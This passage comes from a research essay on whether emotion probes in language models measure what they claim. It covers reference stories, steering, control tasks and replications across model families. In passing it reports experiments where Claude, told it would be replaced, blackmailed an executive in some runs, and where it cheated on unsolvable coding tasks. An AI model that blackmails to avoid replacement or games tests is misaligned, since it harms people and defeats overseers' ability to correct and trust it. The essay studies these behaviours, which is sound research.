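If the fear score on the user's words doesn't reflect the user's own fear, it could reflect several other things. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation, which would make it a score for danger. It could also reflect the alarm in the reply the model is about to write, or the fear the user would feel on learning what the dose does.

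The analyst can test the reply explanation by telling the model to translate the message into French, so that the reply will contain a cheerful sentence and no warning. The instruction has to come before the message, because activations on the message can't depend on anything that follows it. If the "terrified" score still rises with the dose, then it can rise even when the model isn't preparing a warning.

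A similar ambiguity appeared in one of the longer transcripts. A user sent a confused message full of misused technical terms, and the "afraid" score rose as the model considered, in its written reasoning, whether the user might be suffering from disorganized thinking. Nobody in the conversation had expressed fear. Sofroniew and colleagues reasonably interpret the score as the assistant's concern for the user, but a bank that interpreted it as the customer's fear would be wrong.

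The analyst can measure how much of a score comes from danger and how much from fear by varying the two independently. These invented scores are for a user who has taken a safe or a dangerous dose and is either cheerful or frightened about it.

| | Cheerful user | Frightened user |
|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous dose | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Fear raises the score by 0.04 at either dose, and danger raises it by 0.07 whether the user is frightened or cheerful. This probe responds to fear, but more to danger. With a threshold of 0.06, it would flag the cheerful user who has taken too much and miss the frightened user who has taken a normal dose.

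The same design can produce a better probe. The reference set would need calm characters in danger, such as a firefighter at work, and frightened characters who are safe, such as a child who has mistaken a coat for an intruder. Write $\mu_{FD}$ for the mean activation on stories with fear and danger, $\mu_{CD}$ for calm and danger, and $\mu_{FS}$ and $\mu_{CS}$ for the same two feelings in safety. The direction is then

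$$v_{\text{fear}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{FD} - \mu_{CD}) + (\mu_{FS} - \mu_{CS})\right].$$

If danger adds the same amount to an activation whether the character is calm or frightened, that amount cancels within the first pair of brackets.

### What the arrangement of the directions can support

Some of the best-known evidence for emotion probes is about the directions themselves rather than their scores on new text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety or joy and excitement, had similar directions. The first principal component of the 171 directions explained 26% of their variance and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. Another axis correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

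These numbers are high, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't find them surprising and treat the result as a sanity check. They expect that a simple word-embedding model applied to the stories, or perhaps just to the 171 emotion words, would give a similar arrangement.

We can test this expectation with the emotion vectors that Hollowell built by averaging fixed token vectors, before any layer runs. Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same result. Across six Gemma 2 models, the main axis of these emotion vectors still correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.48 to 0.51, while the correlation two thirds of the way through the models was 0.71 to 0.78.

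The axis therefore explains about a quarter of the variance in the ratings when it comes from the token vectors, and 50 to 60% when it comes from the later layer. Word choice alone can thus account for a large part of the agreement on pleasantness. For arousal, the token vectors' correlations were only 0.12 to 0.18, none statistically significant, while the later layer's were 0.36 to 0.67. The arousal result is therefore better evidence that the layers add something, although part of that could be better use of vocabulary.

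Even a correlation of 1 with pleasantness would not show that the fear probe measures fear. Suppose the builder accidentally swapped the labels "afraid" and "disgusted". Both emotions are unpleasant, so the correlation over the 45 rated emotions would hardly change, but every fear score would be a disgust score. The directions would also line up with human ratings if all the unpleasant ones measured bad events rather than feelings, and all the pleasant ones measured good events, because they would still run from bad to good.

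Another check projects a direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the words it makes more likely. In Claude, the direction for "afraid" most favoured "panic", "terror" and fragments such as "trem" and "paran". This check would reveal a mislabelled direction, but it can't distinguish a direction that measures fear from one that measures only fear vocabulary, because both would favour the same words.

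### What steering can support

Steering gives stronger evidence than geometry because it changes what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues first had Claude choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data into tables and helping someone defraud elderly people. They tested all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. They also recorded each probe's score on the words describing each activity. The "blissful" probe's scores correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" probe's at −0.74.

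They then added an emotion direction to the activations on half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would be chosen 77% of the time after the first change and 15% of the time after the second. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each emotion's probe had tracked preferences.

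That agreement makes it unlikely that the probes only pick up a by-product that the model never uses. But it doesn't show that each emotion has its own effect, because both measurements could depend on pleasantness alone, with "blissful" at one end and "hostile" at the other, and the 35 emotions were deliberately chosen from both ends. Calculating the correlation among only the unpleasant emotions would better test whether fear, sadness and anger have different effects.

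The blackmail experiments provide some evidence that they do. In one version of the scenario about an executive's affair, the assistant also learns that a new system will soon replace it. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical activation length, raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting the same amount of "desperate", or adding "calm", reduced it to zero. Pleasantness can't explain the whole pattern, because "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail. Anger increased blackmail at low strength, but at high strength the model told the entire company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

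The experiments used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognized the scenario as a test. A builder who repeats them should also steer with directions of the same length that are unrelated to emotion, to see how much any disturbance of that size changes the rate.

None of this shows that a given reading in a natural chat is correct. Suppose an activation $h$ contains an amount of fear $f$ along a direction $a$ and an amount of danger $d$ along a direction $b$. The probe's reading is

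$$h \cdot v = f\,(a \cdot v) + d\,(b \cdot v) + \text{other terms}.$$

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation. If $w$ is the direction in which a small change most affects the behaviour, then steering changes the behaviour by roughly

$$\alpha\,(w \cdot v).$$

The experiment measures $w \cdot v$. How much a reading reflects fear rather than danger depends on $a \cdot v$ and $b \cdot v$, which don't appear in the second formula. Adding a direction could therefore have a large effect on blackmail even if most of the direction's natural variation in support chats comes from danger, topic or message length.

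The steering strength matters too. An activation at a right angle to the direction has a cosine of zero. Steering at 0.05 raises the cosine to 0.05, and steering at 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, raises it to 0.45. If scores in the bank's chats only range from −0.02 to 0.02, the experiments were run under conditions that never occur in those chats.

Zare (2026) further objects in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that steering with a direction that encodes only the meaning of "desperate" could also change what a model writes, because models predict text partly from the meanings of words. On this view, steering with "desperate" makes the model write what a desperate character would do, and the direction need not track any state of the assistant. Steering alone can't rule out this explanation.

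### Convergent, discriminant and control tests

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to organize such evidence. They recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). The invented correlations below come from two probes and from people who read the same messages.

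| | Fear probe | Sadness probe | Readers: fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness probe | 0.70 | | |
| Readers: fear | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| Readers: sadness | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The fear probe correlates with readers' fear ratings at 0.60, but it correlates more strongly with the sadness probe, at 0.70, although readers see much less connection between fear and sadness. The two probes must share something that the emotions don't, perhaps general negativity or the style of the stories. One remedy is to subtract the average score of the other unpleasant emotions from the fear score and check whether the remainder still correlates with readers' fear ratings.

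Keeman's data contain a real example of a method outweighing a trait. In four of the six models, the activations grouped more by whether a text came from the set that names emotions or from the scenes than by which emotion it conveyed. The two sets differ in author, source and vocabulary, any of which could be responsible. Whichever is responsible, a probe built on one set may score the other inaccurately for reasons unrelated to emotion.

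Discriminant tests are most informative when they compare similar emotions. Zare lists pairs that differ in roughly one respect. Fear concerns a present, identified threat, while anxiety concerns a vague future one. Guilt is about an act, and shame is about the self. If a fear probe scores a stranger at the door no higher than a general worry about money next year, it might still be useful to the bank, but "unease" would be a better name for it.

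An intervention that seems specific to one emotion can also work through a general emotional signal. Keeman copied activations from a text about one emotion into the model's processing of a text about another, a method known as activation patching. When the emotions differed, all 17 attempts succeeded, compared with 75 to 87.5% of attempts when they matched. Keeman concludes that the copied activations carry a general signal that something is emotional, which helps the model name the emotion of the text it is processing. However, the paper also describes success as a shift toward the emotion of the source text, and by that definition the same result would mean that the specific emotion had been carried over. A repeat should count separately how often the model names the emotion of the text it is processing and how often it shifts toward the emotion of the source text.

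A trained probe needs a further check, because it may learn the task from the labels rather than find the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so a probe could only succeed by memorizing words. The selectivity of a probe is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

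They found that a linear probe and a small neural network identified parts of speech about equally well, but the network was much better at the meaningless task. The network's high accuracy on the real task was therefore weaker evidence about the activations.

For emotions, the builder could give each story topic a random emotion label and test on new stories about the same topics. Suppose one probe gets 70% of the real emotions and 55% of the random labels right, while another gets 65% and 15%. The second is less accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 50 points instead of 15, so it is better evidence that the activations separate emotions. This check matters less for a probe built from averages, which has much less freedom to memorize. A more useful control for that kind of probe is to build directions for unrelated features of the same stories, such as whether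 it is raining, and see whether they pick out frightened customers equally well.

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2022) stresses that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Steering helps test whether the model uses the information, but control tasks don't. A probe therefore needs both steering and control tasks, along with the tests of meaning in the table of explanations.

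Zare applies four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for claims about what a model believes. An internal representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. The emotion directions best meet the condition of use, because of the steering results. On coherence, Zare notes that researchers have not yet systematically tested whether the representation stays the same when someone rephrases a text without changing its meaning. This is easy to test for a probe. The bank could have each of 50 messages rewritten in ten ways, then compare how much the fear score varies among versions of the same message with how much it varies between messages. If rewording changes the score as much as going from calm to frightened does, the score mostly measures wording.

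Zare also holds that accuracy has no direct equivalent for emotion, because fear is appropriate or inappropriate rather than true or false. That seems right for a claim about the model's own state. It applies less to a score for the customer's fear, because the customer either is frightened or isn't, and the bank can at least ask them.

### What the probe adds to a reader

A probe can pass all of these tests without providing any information we couldn't get from the transcript. If the customer writes "I'm shaking, please help", anyone can see the fear. The bank might still want a probe that agrees with a careful reader, because it may be cheaper than paying one. But if the probe adds nothing to what the reader can already see, no one has shown that it measures an internal state.

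The test therefore needs a strong text-only baseline. Word counts did surprisingly well against activations on emotion stories and descriptions, but they are only the minimum baseline. The bank should also ask a capable language model to rate the customer's fear from exactly the text the probe had access to. For a score taken at the colon before the ninth reply, that text is everything up to and including the colon.

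Agreement with an outcome $y$ can then be divided between the two. If $p$ is the probe's score and $t$ is the text reader's rating, the partial correlation is

$$r_{py \cdot t} = \frac{r_{py} - r_{pt}\, r_{ty}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pt}^2)(1 - r_{ty}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the outcome is how frightened customers were during the chat, as reported in a survey afterwards. The probe correlates with the outcome at 0.6, the reader correlates with it at 0.8, and the two correlate with each other at 0.75. The numerator of the partial correlation is $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$, so adding the probe doesn't improve on the reader's prediction, despite the probe's correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. If the probe and the reader correlated at only 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.38, and using both would explain 69% of the variance, up from 64% with the reader alone.

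Even that gain could be misleading. A reader's ratings contain some noise, and a second reader would also improve the prediction by averaging some of it out, so the probe should add more than a second reader does. The outcome should also come from a source other than the transcript, such as a survey or a record of what happened later. If people produced the labels by reading the transcript, a perfect reader would match them exactly, and a probe could only make up for the mistakes of an imperfect one.

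If a probe's score is meant to describe the model itself, the natural check is to compare it with what the model does next. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and the "desperate" score before the model began to write was generally higher for the versions that led to more blackmail. This comes closer than steering does to testing scores that arise without intervention. But with only six prompts, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and someone who read the prompts might have ranked them as well as the probe did.

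A better experiment could use the coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. Steering with "desperate" made cheating much more common, and in the example that Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the text showed no sign of desperation. A probe might therefore detect something that a reader would miss, but testing this requires ordinary runs, because in steered runs the score is high only because the researchers raised it. Without steering, the model cheated on that task 30% of the time, so 200 runs would give about 60 with cheating and 140 without. The analyst could take the "desperate" score just before the model first mentions a shortcut, and ask a text reader to predict cheating from the same part of the transcript. The reader would see how many attempts had failed, which probably affects both the score and the cheating. If adding the score still improved the prediction, the probe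 would have detected something about the model's processing that the reader had missed.

An analyst can also keep the text fixed and change the model. If two models process the same transcript, a reader can't tell from the text why one goes on to cheat and the other doesn't. If the difference between their "desperate" scores predicts the difference in their behaviour over many transcripts, that information must come from the activations. The analyst would first need to put the two models' scores on a common scale, because the same number may not mean the same thing in both.

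## Repeating the test on other models

An emotion probe could pass every test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still fail on the model a bank uses. The two models may differ in architecture, training data and post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The reference stories often differ too, because some researchers have each model write its own. If a probe works on one model but fails on another, we therefore don't know which of these differences caused the failure.

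Several researchers have repeated parts of the original study on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their code or stories, so anyone repeating the study had to rebuild the procedure from its description.

### The geometry in Gemma and Apertus

In September 2026, Hollowell applied the procedure to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant. The main axis of its emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85), compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.80), compared with 0.66 in Claude. Only 45 emotions had ratings, so the intervals are wide and both differences could be due to chance.

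Hollowell also sorted Gemma's 171 vectors into ten families and compared them with Claude's. Agreement averaged 0.66, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical families. That is almost as high as the 0.69 agreement between two sortings of Gemma's own vectors from different random starting points. The arousal axis was less stable. When Hollowell used random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer matched the second axis in two of every three, and he doesn't count it as replicated.

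One further result concerns natural text. In 723 documents that had produced the highest scores, Hollowell measured how closely each pair of emotion scores rose and fell together from token to token. The pattern of these correlations matched the pattern of cosines between the directions at 0.91. However, some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. If the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the activations scatter, the scores on two unit directions $u$ and $v$ have the correlation

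$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}.$$

When the activations scatter equally in every direction, this equals the cosine between $u$ and $v$, whatever the text is about. The match is therefore weak evidence that fear and anxiety occur together in people's writing.

Hollowell points out that, with the code and stories missing, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 0.72 and 0.81 is due to the model and how much to the stories. That would require running the new stories through Claude or the original stories through Gemma, and outsiders can do neither. The details of the procedure could also matter. Hollowell cites work by Jeong in which implementation choices alone reduced the agreement between studies to almost nothing.

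In October 2026, Hollowell extended the test to six Gemma 2 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. All six had a clear valence axis (0.71 to 0.78), while the arousal axis varied more (0.36 to 0.67). The cosines between emotions formed nearly the same pattern in every model, with agreement above 0.99 in all nine comparisons. The six results are not independent confirmations, because the models come from one family and were given the same stories. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Google trained the two smaller sizes to imitate a larger model and trained the largest from scratch.

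Van der Ben and colleagues (June 2026) had Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B each read its own stories and the other's, which separates the effect of the model that wrote a story from the effect of the model that read it. The table shows how strongly the main axis correlated with valence at the best layer and two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Best layer | Two-thirds depth |
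|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.69 (layer 21) |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.57 (layer 21) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 (layer 13) | 0.02 (layer 28) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.10 (layer 28) |

At the best layers, switching to Gemma's stories raised the correlation by 0.04 in both models, and switching to Gemma as the reader raised it by 0.07 with both sets of stories. With nine stories per emotion, differences this small could easily be noise. The differences at two-thirds depth are much larger. Someone who followed the rule of thumb and built a probe there would find a clear valence axis in Apertus-8B but almost none in Gemma-4-E4B, where the correlation drops sharply after layer 16.

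The later layers of Gemma-4-E4B may still contain the information. On a measure where 1 means two layers arrange the emotions identically, every pair of its layers scored at least 0.73. The main axis in the later layers may reflect something other than pleasantness. A fear probe could still work at layer 28, but the builder would have to test it there.

### Scenarios and steering in Llama

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated a different part of the original study, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama apparently wrote all 205,200 stories itself. Hong chose Llama because it had done best in a small trial of several open models, so the results probably make the method look more general than it is.

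Hong wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a daughter's first steps, and scored each with the twelve matching probes. The intended emotion came first for nine messages, where guessing would get about one. In Hollowell's planned version of this test, on base Gemma 2 27B, the intended emotion came first for none of the messages. The two studies differed in model family, post-training and writers, and Hollowell ranked the intended emotion against more other emotions. We can't tell from these two results which difference mattered.

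In a second test, Hong changed a number in each of six messages, such as a dose of Tylenol. The score changed in the expected direction for 19 of 24 combinations of message and emotion, where guessing would give 12. Hong calls these scores cosines, but they range from about −1.5 to 2, and a cosine must be between −1 and 1. If they are projections, their sizes can't be compared with Claude's. The ranking of emotions for a single message would be the same either way, so this problem doesn't affect the nine correct messages.

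The probes also tracked Llama's preferences about as well as they had tracked Claude's. The correlation between the "hostile" score and the model's rating of an activity was −0.71, compared with −0.74 in Claude. Steering, however, had the opposite effect on ratings. In Claude, "blissful" had raised ratings by hundreds of points and "hostile" had lowered them by hundreds. In Llama, "content" lowered the ratings of the steered activities by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a probe's link to preferences and its steering effect was −0.96, compared with 0.85 in Claude.

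Hong's explanation for the reversal is that steering with a pleasant emotion lowers the ratings of harmful activities more than it raises the ratings of helpful ones, so the average falls. An earlier trial that left out most of the harmful activities fits this explanation. Steering with "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 in that trial and lowered it by 4.5 in the full run. But Claude chose among the same kinds of activities and showed no reversal, so the mix of activities can't be the whole explanation.

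Hong's explanation for the small effects is less convincing. Hong argues that Llama has weaker preferences, and its category ratings do span a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. However, steering with "content" in Llama had an effect 46 times smaller than steering with "blissful" in Claude. Weak preferences should also be easier to change. Raising the log-odds of a choice from 2 to 3 increases its probability from 0.88 to 0.95, while raising them from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it from 0.57 to 0.62. The second rise in log-odds is a fifth as large but changes the probability by two thirds as much. A simpler possible explanation is that Hong steered at a single layer, while the original paper refers to "middle layers" without giving a number.

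### What the replications leave out

The original study covered all five kinds of test in this table. The replications cover them unevenly.

| Replication | Extraction | Geometry | Implicit scenarios | Steering | Turn-by-turn readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowell, Gemma 2 27B base | New stories by Claude | Valence yes, arousal conditional | Failed as planned | No | No |
| Hollowell, six Gemma 2 models | Same stories | Yes | Side comparison at 27B | No | No, one average per dialogue |
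| van der Ben and colleagues, two models | Stories by both models | Valence yes, arousal weak | No | No | No |
| Hong, Llama 3.1 8B | Stories apparently by Llama | No | 9 of 12 correct | Effect reversed | No |

None of these replications followed an emotion score through a conversation. The closest are Hollowell's average scores on neutral dialogues, which can't show whether a score rises when a customer becomes frightened.

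Studies other than these replications fill in a little of the last column. Bollepally and colleagues scored users' messages and the replies to them in a small Llama model, which covers one exchange but not a long chat. The tests that followed a probe over many turns concerned persuasion, factuality and the user's age. They suggest that a probe can be followed this way in other models, but not that a fear probe would give good readings.

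Pain has been tested in more models, using single sentences. Hollowell describes a study in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a pain direction from averages in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. On two datasets, the direction separated painful sentences from matched controls in every model, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, so the method isn't limited to Claude or Gemma. However, a matched pair of sentences is much more like a reference story than like the ninth turn of a support chat.

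### What each model needs of its own

A concept direction is a list of numbers that has meaning only in the model it came from. The three sizes of Gemma 2 have activations with 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 numbers, so a direction from one can't be multiplied with an activation from another. A direction can also fail to transfer between models whose activations have the same length. Suppose one model has fear at $(1, 0)$ and joy at $(0, 1)$, while another has fear at $(0, 1)$ and joy at $(-1, 0)$. The angle between fear and joy is the same in both, but the first model's fear probe would give a score of zero to the second model's activations on frightening text.

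A fitted map can partly translate one model's emotion vectors into another's. Hollowell fitted a rotation and rescaling on four fifths of the emotions, then used it to predict the rest. From the smallest base model to the largest, the prediction for each of the 171 emotions was closest to the correct vector, with a median cosine of 0.972. Near-synonyms probably made this easier. In Gemma 2 27B, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so fitting the map to one nearly fits it to the other. Leaving out all the fear words at once would be a stricter test.

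The map also saves little work, because fitting it requires emotion vectors from the new model. It covers only the differences between emotions, so it doesn't capture how a long chat or a speaker marker shifts the new model's activations. A bank that changes models should rebuild the probe from the same stories and keep its labelled chats for testing.

The builder also needs to recheck the layer, as Gemma-4-E4B shows. The builder should use the same procedure to choose a layer for each model, rather than reuse the same layer or relative depth. One such procedure is to try every third layer on a small set of labelled chats, choose the best and then test it on other chats.

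Scores from different models have no common scale. In Gemma 2 27B, the average length of an activation grows from about 940 after the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31, so even within one model a projection of 50 means something different at each layer. Converting scores to standard deviations from the model's own ordinary chats helps, but typical scores can still differ between emotions. Hollowell found that "playful" stories scored 3.9 standard deviations above natural text on the "playful" probe, while "upset" stories scored less than 1.2 above it on the "upset" probe. A threshold of 2 standard deviations would flag a typical playful story but miss a typical upset one. The bank therefore needs a baseline and a threshold for each concept in each model.

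The results of checks for a change of meaning don't carry over between models either. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in the largest Gemma 3 model was mostly absent from the smallest, so a probe that is stable in one size may not be stable in another.

### One probe set for two versions of a model

A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture, and post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a probe from one can at least produce a score in the other. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the post-trained Claude's probes to both versions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and at 0.67 on challenging ones. The changes in score from the base to the post-trained version correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of prompt.

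Hollowell cautions that this comparison assumes the directions themselves stayed the same. Suppose the same text contains an amount of fear $f$ in both versions, but the fear direction has rotated during post-training, so that the old and new directions have a cosine of 0.8. The post-trained model's probe then reads

$$f \ \text{in the post-trained model}, \qquad 0.8f \ \text{in the base model}.$$

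An analyst would conclude that post-training had raised the model's fear score by 25%. With the base model's probe, the readings would be swapped, and post-training would seem to have lowered the score. The correlation of 0.67 could therefore reflect a real change in how the model responds to challenging prompts, a rotation, or both.

Hollowell's October study makes a large change in the geometry less likely, at least for Gemma 2. Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.05 to 0.06 at every size and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.02 to 0.14. Both average changes were below the 0.15 threshold Hollowell had set in advance. At 27B, the valence correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.77, which is about half the gap between base Gemma and Claude. Post-training might explain part of that gap, although the arousal correlation moved further from Claude's.

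Other comparisons gave similar results. Hollowell notes that *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* found only a few points' difference in probe accuracy between pre-trained and fine-tuned models, and that Reichman and colleagues found the order of emotions along the main axes largely unchanged. But these results don't show that an old probe would work on a new model. If all the emotion vectors rotated together, the cosines between them would stay the same and a refitted probe would work equally well, but the old probe would give wrong readings on the new model. The truth direction that Sturgeon and colleagues refitted after further training had a cosine of only 0.40 with the original, which is a reason for caution about reusing old probes.

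Some emotions are riskier to carry over to another model than others. Hollowell aligned the two main axes of each pair of Gemma models, then measured how far tuning had moved each emotion. At every model size, "regretful" was among the five emotions that moved most, and "guilty" was among the top six. The rankings at the smallest and largest sizes correlated at 0.81. Changes in probe scores on neutral dialogues were much less consistent across sizes. At 27B, tuning lowered the scores for guilt and nostalgia and raised those for "resigned", "docile" and several kinds of anxiety, but this pattern correlated at only 0.23 and 0.17 with the patterns at the smaller sizes.

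An analyst who wants to compare two versions of a model should build a probe in each and apply both probes to both versions. The cosine between the two fear directions is meaningful here because the versions share coordinates. If the fear score rises after post-training on both probes, the activations have probably shifted toward fear. If the result depends on the probe, a rotation of the fear direction is more likely. Each version also needs its own baseline.

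### A minimum design

For a follow-up study, Hollowell proposes a second model family in which some models read both the original stories and stories by a different writer, so that a failure can be traced to the family or to the stories. A test of whether probes work on conversations needs labelled conversations as well. At a minimum, it would include:

- two model families, with two sizes of each
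- one reference set that all four models read
- one further reference set written by each model
- the same labelled conversations for all four models

Each model then has two fear probes, one built from the shared stories and one from its own. The shared-story probes let us compare models on the same text, while comparing the two probes within a model shows the effect of changing the stories. The AUROCs below are invented.

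| Model | Probe from shared stories | Probe from its own stories |
|---|---|---|
| Family A, small | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Family A, large | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Family B, small | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Family B, large | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The small model in family B yields a good probe from the shared stories but a bad one from its own, so the problem lies in the stories it wrote. A researcher who had used only each model's own stories would conclude that the method fails on this model. If a second model's probe built from the small model's stories also does badly, that would confirm that the stories are poor whichever model reads them.

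None of the four models should have written the shared stories or the assistant's turns in the labelled conversations, because a model might have an advantage on text it wrote. The conversations are then replays for all four. A smaller set of on-policy chats, in which each model writes its own replies, would show whether the results also hold there, but those chats need separate labels. Both sizes in a family should have had the same kind of training, which was not the case for Gemma 2.

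Repeating the test takes a modest amount of computing. Hong's stories took about 16 hours to generate on two graphics processors, and Hollowell's whole first replication used about 30 processor-hours. The extra reference sets may not need to be large either, since Hong's directions from 50 and from 1,200 stories per emotion had a cosine of about 0.95. Labelling the conversations probably takes the most work, but the same labels can be used for every model.

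Four models is still a small sample. If a method worked on only half of all models, it would succeed on four independent models by luck one time in 16. But models from the same family are not independent, so four models from two families could amount to only two independent tests, and the method would pass both one time in four. Adding a third family would therefore usually be more informative than adding a third size. The researcher should also name every model in advance and report every result, including failures.
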